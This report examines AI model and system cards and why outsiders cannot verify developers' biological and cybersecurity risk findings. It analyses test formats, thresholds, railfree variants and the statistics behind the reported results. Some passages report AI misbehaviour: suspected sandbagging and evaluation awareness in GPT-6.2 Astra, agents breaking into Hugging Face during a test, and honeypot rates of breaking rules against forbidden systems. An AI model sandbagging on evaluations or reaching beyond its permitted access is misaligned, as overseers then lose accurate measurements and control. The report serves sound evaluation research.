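# Model Cards as Evidence: Why Outside Researchers Cannot Verify Developers' Pre-Deployment Risk Findings

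## What model cards and system cards are, and what kind of evidence they give

A model card or system card is a document that an AI developer publishes when it releases a model. It describes what the model is for, how it scored on tests, what risks the developer found and what the developer did about them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind usually publish one with each major release. Some developers prefer "system card" because the document also covers the filters and other software around the model, but usage varies, so this report uses "card" for both.

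Cards for the most capable models, known as frontier models, contain risk findings, which are the developer's conclusions about dangers such as how much a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The developer usually chooses the tests, runs them and interprets the scores, and it withholds some of the information a reader would need to check the findings. Anthropic states in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it ran most of the evaluations in-house.

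### From two pages to two hundred

Model cards were originally meant to do much less. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one to two pages. The proposal was aimed at systems such as face detectors, whose failures tended to surface only after people had begun to use them. For example, Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition software failed to detect her own face. The record had nine headings, including basic model details, intended use, metrics, evaluation data, training data, ethical considerations and caveats. Its main content was test results broken down by group, so that a good average could not hide a bad result for, say, darker-skinned women.

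Mitchell and colleagues left much to the developer's discretion. They wrote that the model details section should not force a company to reveal proprietary training techniques, and accepted that some developers could not describe their training data. They also wanted the card to name the developer, partly so that readers could infer conflicts of interest. Their two worked examples were a smile detector trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that other researchers can download, and a publicly available detector of toxic comments, so readers who doubted the figures could start checking them.

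Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, adopted the format, and it spread. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) calls model cards the primary way developers tell users about a model. The paper compares ten published cards with a list of 43 things that developers should document under ethics guidelines. All ten cards included some information on the quality of the data, the process and the results, but only one gave details of an audit.

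OpenAI published a system card alongside GPT-4 in March 2023, and other frontier developers took up the practice. These documents have become longer since the original proposal, and their purpose has changed. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Its first chapter of results concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for catastrophic risks, which commit it to testing its models against set thresholds and publishing the results. A card of this kind also serves as the developer's public account of its decision to release a model.

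*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives two reasons for publishing such results: evidence for safety claims builds public trust, and outsiders can scrutinise the methods. But a long card that seems candid may win trust without giving outsiders enough detail to scrutinise the methods.

### How developers test for danger

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. For instance, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio created the Virology Capabilities Test, in which the model has to troubleshoot laboratory protocols.

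Developers compare the results with capability thresholds in their own safety policies. These thresholds are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards or limits on release. For example, a model reaches Anthropic's CB-1 threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon.

A model's score depends partly on elicitation, which is everything testers do to draw out its best performance, including prompts, tools, extra training, repeated attempts and computing budget. When SecureBio tested an unreleased model on four sets of biology questions, it set the model's "thinking" level to extra high, which gives the model more room to reason before it answers. SecureBio had two checkpoints of the model (versions saved before release) and ran the questions on the more recent one. The version a company eventually sells may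 differ from both.

Safeguards are measures against misuse. Developers train some into the model, so that it refuses certain requests, and build others as separate filters on its inputs and outputs. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as one model with identical weights (the numbers set by training), but their safeguards differ, so Fable 5.1 blocks work in biology and cybersecurity that Mythos 5.1 will do for vetted customers.

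Safeguards also make a model's abilities harder to measure, because a refusal to answer can look like an inability to answer. SecureBio found that two earlier models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, refused between 35 and 90 per cent of the questions in some of its biology tests, but did better than the newer checkpoint on the questions they answered. This comparison is rough, because the answered questions may have been easier. Developers therefore keep variants without refusals or filters, which they call "helpful-only" or "railfree". OpenAI gave METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, a railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol and the final checkpoint.

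### Claim, report, attestation, verification

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which the company released on 22 September 2026, states that Anthropic sees no indication that the model can develop novel offensive cyber capabilities. Taken alone, this is a claim, meaning a conclusion that the developer puts its name to. A report of evidence also gives the tests, conditions and scores on which the conclusion rests. The Mythos 5.1 card, for example, has separate sections on four tests of cyber capability. Such a report gives readers details to dispute, which a bare claim does not, but the developer is still the only one who saw what happened in the tests.

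An attestation is a statement by an outside organisation of what it did or saw and what it concluded. The attestation's value depends on the scope of the work and the terms of access, which are often narrower than a casual reader would assume. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) tested how far the model might speed up AI research and development. The testing was unpaid, took place over ten business days, and used the kind of remote connection that software developers use. METR drafted its summary, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version that appears in the card. METR adds that it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

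The terms for GPT-5.6 Sol were tighter in one respect, because METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published.

Verification means establishing that a reported finding is accurate, either by repeating the measurement independently or by inspecting the records behind it. Little published work comes close to this. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 is a step toward it. The report covers the risk that the model itself might undermine the people using it, and Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version, so the reviewers could judge an argument that the public could see only in part. However, even a careful reviewer of a company's report can still depend on the company for the facts in it. Whether such a review verifies a number depends on whether the reviewers have access to the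 underlying logs and transcripts.

Readers can easily miss these distinctions in an announcement. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), says that external evaluators, including METR and a firm called Frontier Design, tested the model before release. METR's own account of its work shows that its testing did not cover everything in the card, but a hurried reader could take the post to mean that outsiders had checked all of it, including the biology findings.

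### Accurate results that mislead

Verification establishes whether a result was reported accurately, but not whether the result is valid evidence about the real-world risk it is meant to measure.

Reed and colleagues describe a case in which test scores, even if accurate, could hide a model's improvement at troubleshooting virology experiments. OpenAI's April 2025 card for o3 reported a score of 59 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, the same as the older model o1. OpenAI had used a multiple-choice format in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio later ran both models in the format it recommends, in which the model has to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent while o1 scored 35 per cent.

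Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached its ceiling and could no longer separate a good model from a better one. The format may not explain the whole discrepancy, because OpenAI had also used an early variant of the test with a slightly different set of questions. Either way, an auditor could have confirmed both scores of 59 per cent without correcting the mistaken inference.

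### One finding, link by link

In a typical risk finding, Anthropic writes in the summary of the Opus 5.5 card that it treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern existing weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which concern novel ones. Anthropic had described the CB-2 threshold more plainly in the Mythos 5.1 card, as the point at which a model can functionally replace rare expert talent, which the company regards as the limiting factor in developing a novel weapon.

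A chain of six links connects the model to that sentence, and each link requires different information.

| Link | In the Opus 5.5 finding | What a reader would need |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Claude Opus 5.5 | The exact checkpoint, the safeguards active during each test, and grounds for thinking that customers get the same checkpoint |
| Test | A "portfolio" of chemical and biological evaluations | The tasks, or a fair sample of them, and a reason to think that a model which fails them could not help make a novel weapon |
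| Score | Results on each test, and weaknesses that the testers saw | The elicitation, the number of attempts, the grading rules, the margin of error and the transcripts |
| Comparison | "Only modestly" different from Mythos 5.1 | Both models' results under the same conditions, and the scores of human experts |
| Threshold | CB-2, as Anthropic's policy defines it | The wording in force at the time, and the result that would have crossed the line |
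| Conclusion | CB-1, not CB-2 | How the company weighed results that pointed in different directions, and whether anyone disagreed |

Readers need to know which version of a model produced a score to interpret it, and even that can take some care to work out. By default, the results in the Mythos 5.1 card come from the final checkpoints. But Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in the summary as having "more permissive safeguards" than Fable 5.1 and, a few pages later, as having no safeguards. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic tested malicious agent use without the extra safeguards that customers encounter, and tested covert influence campaigns on a helpful-only variant. These choices are defensible, because testing underlying ability and testing the product require different versions.

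Anthropic's finding about Opus 5.5 relies heavily on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on "several of the weaknesses" that the company had considered disqualifying in that model. Anthropic said it held the Mythos 5.1 finding "with some uncertainty", and any mistake in that finding would carry over to the one about Opus 5.5. The word "several" also leaves open the possibility that Opus 5.5 improved on the other weaknesses. A reader would want to know which ones, and how many modest improvements from one model to the next would add up to crossing the threshold.

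The commentator thezvi raised that last worry again in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, which discusses the card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Thezvi agreed with Anthropic that the new model fell short of CB-2, and then asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. The same gap appeared the year before in the three cards from spring 2025 that Reed and colleagues examined. None of the three developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) specified concretely what result would have overturned its conclusions about capability.

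Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section on an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. An earlier post by thezvi, *Claude Opus 4.8*, described a change from testing whether a model could significantly help threat actors to testing whether it could substitute for scarce human expertise. He considers the new threshold strictly harder to reach, and objects that Anthropic called the change a revision in its policy but a clarification in the card. Anthropic argues that scarce expertise is the true bottleneck. If so, the narrower wording is more valid. Either way, "not CB-2" can mean different things in different cards.

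Finally, the conclusion is a judgement. No score on a biology test equals "can replace a rare expert", so people at the company have to decide whether the weaknesses they saw are serious enough to rule that out. The verb "treat" suits the CB-1 half of the sentence because a company can apply a threshold's safeguards without proving that the model has reached it. An error in that half would block some legitimate work unnecessarily, but an error in the CB-2 half would put a more dangerous model on sale with safeguards chosen for a less dangerous one. The negative finding therefore needs stronger evidence.

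Anthropic publishes its policy, so anyone can read the threshold and criticise it. Readers must take the company's word about the checkpoint, the transcripts and the deliberations, which stay private unless it gives someone access.

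## What the cards report about biological and chemical risk

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI rates both models as High in biology and chemistry, one level below Critical, the highest level. OpenAI defined these levels in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. High meant that a model could meaningfully help people with basic training create known biological or chemical threats. Critical meant that it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process without human involvement.

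Anthropic's line between CB-1 and CB-2 falls in nearly the same place, and the company puts both Claude Opus 5.5 and the later Claude Mythos 5.2 below CB-2. Neither company still has to show that its best model is too weak to help an amateur with a known weapon before releasing it. The cards now have to support the claim that the model cannot yet supply what a rare specialist would bring to a new weapon, which is harder to test with a set of questions.

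The amount of evidence in a card varies widely by company. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what seven developers had published by July 2025. Anthropic reported more than ten biological and chemical evaluations of Claude Opus 4, across 16 pages, with scores for people and for other models. Google DeepMind gave moderate detail on Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek reported no such evaluations for R1.

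### Questions about biology and laboratory work

The cheapest kind of test is a set of questions. Some test recall of facts. Others describe an experiment or protocol containing a fault that the model has to find. These troubleshooting questions come closer to testing practical help, because a beginner in a laboratory spends much of the time trying to work out why something failed.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (30 October 2026) shows how a developer combines such tests. The model is meant for life-science research, and the card has sections on medicinal chemistry and genomics as well as on risk. Under "Biological and Chemical", OpenAI lists four sets of questions (on protocols, troubleshooting, biorisk knowledge and virology) and four computational prediction tasks. The virology set has "multi-select" in its name, which suggests that OpenAI now uses the format SecureBio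 recommends. None of the eight names refers to chemistry. OpenAI's ratings also cover chemical weapons, so it is unclear how much of the evidence behind them, if any, concerns chemistry.

Interpreting a score on any of these tests requires at least a human baseline and a margin of error. A score of 40 per cent could be poor or better than most virologists would manage, and a rise of a few points between models may be due to chance. Reed and colleagues found that, for the Virology Capabilities Test, OpenAI's 2025 card for o3 and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 gave human scores without confidence intervals, while Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro gave confidence intervals without human scores. None of the three cards contained an example question from any benchmark.

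Even a well-documented score is better evidence against a risk than for one. A model that answers every question and does badly probably lacks the knowledge. A model that does well has it, but someone would still have to choose a workable plan, carry it out and notice when it was going wrong. High scores are also now routine. SecureBio found that one unreleased model beat all of its human expert scores on these "static" question sets. Questions this easy for a model are subject to the same ceiling effect that may have hidden o3's progress.

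The GPT-6.2 results may illustrate this problem. According to thezvi, the models did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's tests for the High level and slightly better overall on its tests for Critical. He suspects sandbagging, meaning that the model scored below its ability because it recognised a test. OpenAI does report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor. Outside testers also disagreed. Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes.

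Sandbagging is a serious possibility, but there are more ordinary explanations. Scores near the top of a test can fall by chance. OpenAI also adjusted both models' refusal boundaries after it saw them become easier to jailbreak, so any test that ran with refusals in place could show a drop unrelated to ability. Thezvi admits that his worry here comes more from a general concern about sandbagging than from these scores.

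OpenAI writes that it is beginning to prepare for crossing the Critical threshold in biology, and that it is developing four representative scenarios to guide its threat modelling and safeguards.

### Computational biology

Many steps in modern biology are done on a computer, and developers can test a model on those steps directly. They run the model as an agent, so it takes a series of actions with software tools instead of answering once. Unlike a question set, this kind of test requires the model to produce something that works, and a program can often check whether it does.

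SecureBio has two such tests. ABC-Bench is a set of computational tasks relevant to biosecurity, and ABLE is a protein design workflow in which the model uses specialised biological AI tools. The unreleased model that outscored the experts on static questions did well on ABC-Bench but did not surpass other frontier models, and on ABLE it was about level with them after SecureBio corrected the results. A card that reported only the static questions would have made the model look more exceptional.

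OpenAI added a more ambitious test for GPT-6.2. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's description of EUREKA-Bench, in which the model must develop and implement new methods for prediction problems such as enzyme function and protein stability. OpenAI scores the method's accuracy on results the model has not seen and grades its novelty separately. Both grades are needed because a model could score well on accuracy by reusing a standard method, or on novelty with a method that does not work.

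OpenAI runs the test because it believes open-ended scientific creativity might lead to dangerous lines of research that are hard to anticipate. That is plausible, and the test lets the company measure creativity on harmless subjects. But this reasoning holds only if a model that invents good methods for predicting protein stability would also have good ideas about weapons. The novelty grade is also weaker evidence than the accuracy score, because someone or something has to judge what counts as new.

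Anthropic's most recent addition of this type seems to be older. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's September card, reports that the company last introduced an automated CB-2 test, an RNA design task, in the 28 May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8. The reviewers urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 evaluations with third parties and run more tests with human participants.

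### Predicting experiments that nobody has published

Bio-Probe, another new OpenAI test, measures scientific judgement more directly. OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had obtained in 2025 or 2026 and not yet shared publicly. In each trial, the model receives the background to an experiment and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. A model that did this well could help a researcher decide which ideas to test in the lab.

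A model's training data may include a public question or a paper containing its answer, so a high score on most question sets may reflect memorization. This is much less likely when the questions are based on unpublished results.

Bio-Probe's drawback is its small sample. Suppose a model judged 14 of 21 experiments correctly, or 67 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 45 to 83 per cent, which is consistent with both chance and very good judgement. Testing several hypotheses on each experiment would produce more trials, but they would not be independent, and all the experiments come from only seven people. Bio-Probe could detect a large improvement in ability, but a modest one from one model to the next would be hard to distinguish from luck.

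OpenAI calls both Bio-Probe and EUREKA-Bench internal and exploratory. Its card separates "additional informational assessments" from the evaluations it uses to assess the High and Critical levels, so a striking result on a new test does not necessarily change a model's rating.

### Simulated laboratory work

OpenAI's 2025 definition of the Critical threshold includes a model that can carry out laboratory work without human intervention. Sequitur Research tested a related ability in a simulation for the GPT-6.2 card. GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a way to check the results, which would have taken several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to plan the experiment, operate the instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, and it received no further guidance once a run had started.

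The simulation covers much more of the work than a question set does, and it requires the model to deal with its own errors. But it can contain only the failures its designers thought of, and in a real laboratory samples get contaminated and machines jam in ways nobody anticipated. Sequitur also assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, which fits a state programme better than an amateur.

OpenAI admits that it does not yet have even an indicative threshold for a concerning result on this test. The result can therefore serve as a baseline for later models, but it cannot by itself support either rating.

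### Experts looking for dangerous ideas

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from a model and then judge what they received. They can recognise dangerous ideas that the designers of a fixed test did not already know, so red-teaming is better suited than a fixed test to questions about novel weapons.

OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in a new way, by inviting two leading experts in pandemic science to search a railfree variant for sensitive, non-public information about existing and new threats. It asked them to use minimal, open-ended prompts, as an adversary without specialist knowledge might when first looking for an idea. The experts concluded that the model was weak at this and struggled to combine known concepts into creative or novel threats.

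Testing the railfree variant gave a stronger negative result than testing the public product would have. However, minimal prompts are light elicitation, so the exercise indicates much more about what an uninformed person might stumble upon early in a search than about what a skilled team could extract from the model over weeks. The result also depends on the judgement of two people. OpenAI published their overall verdict but withheld the specific findings, saying that the details could draw attention to harmful insights. That is a good reason, but it means readers cannot see how close the model came.

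### The expert exercise for Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's main human test for Mythos 5.2 was a time-limited project. Thezvi quotes the results at length from the card. Participants used the model on 16-hour tasks in one of two scenarios, either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Graders scored the teams' reports for feasibility and on a composite measure.

Afterwards, 13 of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario said that it would have been impossible to complete the task in 16 hours without the model. The graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days. Their estimate for Opus 5.5 had been 8.4 working days.

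Sixteen hours is two ordinary working days, so the graders' figure implies that the model made the work roughly seven times faster. The increase from Opus 5.5 is large for a single model generation. But these figures are opinions about what would have happened without the model. The participants had just spent 16 hours relying on it, and the graders were estimating effort from finished documents. A longer report with more references would take longer to reproduce, even if the plan was no better.

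The plans were apparently not very good. No report to date has scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the graders would spend their 15 days reproducing something they thought unlikely to work. Anthropic describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". For example, the model cited only superficially relevant literature and overestimated the novelty of a minor variation on existing work. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 is highly capable at supporting literature review and computational analysis but poorly calibrated about novelty and which technical details matter.

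The CB-2 threshold requires a model to replace a rare expert, and a model that cannot tell a promising idea from a trivial one does not do that. This is why Anthropic could report such large time savings and still find that the model had not reached the threshold. The highest-rated report came from a team of phage experts, which fits this explanation, although one report is weak evidence.

The case is weaker if speeding up experts also counts. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* says Anthropic's assessment focuses on whether a model can substitute for expert researchers or meaningfully accelerate them. On that reading, the time estimates are evidence for CB-2, although the feasibility scores are evidence against it. An expert who used Mythos 5.2 for reading and calculations but ignored its opinions about novelty might get most of the benefit and be little affected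 by its bad judgement.

Two other things make the feasibility scores hard to interpret. Teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributes partly to its product interfaces and the model's use of tools, so the same model might do better in a set-up with fewer such problems. A score of 3 out of 10 would also be easier to interpret alongside the same graders' scores for two-day plans by experts working alone, because ambitious plans written in two days may rarely score well, whoever writes them.

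Thezvi accepts Anthropic's decision but doubts the method. The results get a little better with each model, and he is not convinced that this kind of exercise would give advance warning of the model that finally overcomes these failures.

### Novices in a real laboratory

An uplift study can provide the missing comparison through measurement instead of opinion. Researchers give one group the model and another ordinary resources, then compare what the two groups achieve. Developers have run such studies themselves. For example, the Future of Life Institute lists an uplift trial on acquiring biological weapons among Anthropic's evaluations of Opus 4. Studies in a physical laboratory are slower and more expensive, but they are the only type described here that tests whether people can carry out the biological procedures.

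In a study published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues randomly divided 153 novices into a group that could use language models from mid-2025 and a group that had the internet without them. In the group with the models, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the other group. With about 77 people in each group, these rates correspond to four and five people.

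The trial could have missed a substantial effect, because the sequence was so difficult that almost everybody failed. Hong and colleagues therefore also combined the results of the separate tasks. They estimated that people with a model were about 1.4 times as successful on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a slight hindrance, no effect (a value of 1) and more than a doubling. This estimate was post hoc, so it carries less weight than an analysis planned in advance.

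The trial is nevertheless a reason for caution about the question sets. The models of mid-2025 did well enough on written biology questions to worry developers, yet their help did not get many beginners through the practical work. The result should not be applied directly to GPT-6.2 or Mythos 5.2, which are more than a year newer. Because the trial studied novices, it is relevant to High and CB-1, the levels at which OpenAI and Anthropic already place their models, but it cannot show whether a model could replace an expert.

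The study is more useful to readers of cards as a comparison for method. Hong and colleagues reported how many people took part, how the groups differed, what counted as success and how uncertain the estimate was. Because these details are public, a critic can see that the main result depends on nine people. The Mythos 5.2 exercise produced much more impressive numbers, but it included no measured comparison, so a critic can check much less.

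### What the cards state and withhold

Companies also differ in whether they publish results. Thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, complained that Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly described a test and said Google had learned a lot from it, but left out the result. He found the same omission in several places in Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5, though that card was 150 pages long and included the company's capability assessments. Google puts some of its safety evidence in a separate document, the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* (November 2025), where Google DeepMind says it will keep looking for further ways its models could provide meaningful uplift.

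The table compares the biological evidence in five cards. For the three 2025 cards, it covers only the Virology Capabilities Test, which all three developers used in some form.

| Card | What the developer states | What it withholds or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (2025) | Human baseline | Test items; confidence intervals |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Human baseline | Test items; confidence intervals |
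| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Confidence intervals | Test items; human baseline |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (2026) | Number and origin of the Bio-Probe results; outline of the simulated laboratory task; use of a railfree variant by the two pandemic experts | The unpublished experiments in Bio-Probe; the experts' specific findings; a level of concern for the simulated laboratory task, which OpenAI has not yet set |
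| Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026) | Time limit and number of participants in the expert exercise; participants' opinions; graders' time estimates; highest feasibility score | The result that would have led Anthropic to conclude that the model had reached CB-2 |

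## What the cards report about cybersecurity risk

OpenAI rates its strongest models one level higher for cybersecurity than for biology. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to thezvi, the November card puts GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol at the same level.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines two ways a model can meet the Critical threshold. It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human intervention. Or it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal. A hardened system has extra defences, so a single mistake in its code is usually not enough to let an attacker in.

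The tests behind such ratings range from short puzzles to attacks on real software that take more than a day.

### Capture-the-flag puzzles

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the designer plants a weakness in a small program or website and hides a string of text, the flag, behind it. The model succeeds if it returns the flag. A program can check the answer, so grading takes little effort and the results are rarely disputable. Anthropic sorted the cyber tests in its Claude Opus 4.5 card by skill, with headings for web, cryptography, networks and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

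The puzzles leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. The model knows there is a weakness and roughly where to look, and nobody is trying to stop it. The puzzles have also become too easy. OpenAI's models went from scoring 27 per cent with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. OpenAI had retired its puzzles by the time it published Astra's card.

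SRE-Bench, a replacement test for reverse engineering, may not stay useful for long either. A model solves a challenge only if it meets all six of the challenge's objectives. With four attempts at each challenge, Astra solved 99.2 per cent and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 68.7 per cent. Astra was therefore close to the maximum score in the first card that included the test. The 262 challenges come from only 19 programs, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

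### Exploiting known flaws

In other tests, the model starts with a real, known flaw and has to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to carry out an attack. This is closer to real work than a puzzle, but it does not test whether the model can find flaws.

ExploitGym has 869 challenges of this type. They cover ordinary programs, the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model is given a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It receives credit only if it retrieves a secret by running its own code on a remote target and a second AI system confirms that it used the intended flaw.

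ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in V8, does give credit for intermediate steps and pools what the model achieved over five attempts. A score of 50 per cent therefore means quite different things on the two tests.

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspects that memory inflated this result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that one. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Bio-Probe's use of unpublished experiments is similar. On this version, Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maintainers.

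On 5 November OpenAI announced a specialist version of Astra. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities within limits that researchers set. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that it scored 48.5 per cent on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1 per cent for the previous specialist model, GPT-5.6 Cyber. The Insider's Russian-language article *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, which cites The Verge, adds a score of 42.4 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

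If each model tried about 869 challenges once, the margin of error on the six-point gap between GPT-6 Cyber and Astra would be about five points either way, so the specialist training probably helped. But the general-purpose model already showed most of the improvement over GPT-5.6 Cyber.

Comparisons over a longer period are less reliable. In June, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5 per cent on ExploitGym, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. That is higher than the later figure for its successor, Astra. A change in the test is at least as likely to explain the difference as a decline in ability at this task. For Astra, OpenAI used an updated version of ExploitGym that kept the model offline and stopped it installing extra software, partly to prevent cheating.

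Results also depend on how many turns a model is allowed. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did best on ExploitBench under the standard limit of 300 turns, but its lead over the other model shrank when OpenAI allowed 600. Without the turn limit, a percentage could show which model is faster but not which is more capable.

Refusals can have an even larger effect. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 per cent of the tasks in RemoteExploitBench, while Astra refused all of them, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). Astra's score of zero therefore reflects its safeguards. GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, which implies a small sample of about 20.

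### A simulated company network

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model has to break into and move through. It tests whether the model can link many steps together, keep track of what it has learned and recover from mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, uses a range called "The Last Ones", in which a model must complete all 32 steps of an attack to finish a run.

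The institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and that a later checkpoint finished 6 of 10 in May. OpenAI reports 7 of 10 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The table adds rough 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated with Wilson's method because the samples are small.

| Model | Finished runs | Plausible range for the true success rate |
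|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 6 to 51 per cent |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 11 to 60 per cent |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint, May | 6 of 10 | 31 to 83 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 10 | 40 to 89 per cent |

A true success rate of 45 per cent is consistent with every row. The Mythos result doubled in a month, but if the two checkpoints were equally good, chance would split their nine successes in twenty runs at least this unevenly about 37 per cent of the time. The two OpenAI models also finished nine runs between them, but their split was more uneven, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 7 per cent of the time. That is better evidence of a real improvement, though still not strong. A tester would need about 40 runs of each model to distinguish reliably between success rates of 30 and 60 per cent.

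The name of the checkpoint matters for the same reason. A reader who saw two results for "Mythos Preview" might reasonably pool them and estimate a success rate of 45 per cent, with an interval from 26 to 66. That would be correct if both results came from the same checkpoint, but otherwise the figure would be an average across two models rather than an estimate for either one. Without the checkpoint's name, the reader also cannot tell whether the May figure reflects a better model or a luckier set of runs.

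One successful run in ten is enough to show that a model can complete the attack, and an attacker who can retry may need only one success. Ten failures would be much less informative, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail all ten runs in about 6 per cent of such tests.

The count of finished runs does not show how close the failures came, since a run that stops at step 31 scores the same as one that stops at step 2. It also leaves out the cost of each attempt. Most importantly, it does not account for active defenders. Security staff at a well-run company might notice the intrusion at an early step and stop it, so a finished run shows what the model could do in a network where nobody responds.

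Results on other simulated attacks depend heavily on how the tester measures success. Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, ran Astra on ten long attack scenarios. Astra solved nine of them at least once, but its average success rate was 59 per cent. The number solved at least once is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, while the average is more relevant to one who has a single chance before the target notices.

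Larger samples are possible when each run takes few resources. OpenAI built ExploitGym Honeypot after its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. It measures whether a model leaves tempting but forbidden systems alone. Without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber broke the rule in 0.07 per cent of runs, compared with 5.51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Cyber. A rate of 0.07 per cent requires more than 1,300 runs, even if the model broke the rule only once. OpenAI declined to explain what GPT-6 Cyber did when it broke the rule, according to Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation*.

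### Finding unknown flaws in real software

The most direct test of the Critical threshold is to give a model a real, widely used program and ask it to break in. No answer exists beforehand, so the model cannot have memorised it. The model succeeds if it produces a working exploit that experts can reproduce.

OpenAI gave Astra this task for a browser and an operating-system kernel. The model had source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model that work on parts of the problem. Experts could supervise for safety and check results but could not offer ideas or steer the research. This rule matters because in ordinary AI-assisted research, a person points the model at promising code and stops it from following dead ends.

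Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. Experts then found that the test version lacked some of the released product's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit, which took another 12 hours. This was a small but important human contribution, because without it OpenAI might have reported a success against a weaker target than the released browser. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's access to a higher level of control within 12 hours.

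Whether these results meet OpenAI's definition depends on the words "many" and "hardened", and two targets are not many. Irregular tested a wider range. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that involved real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

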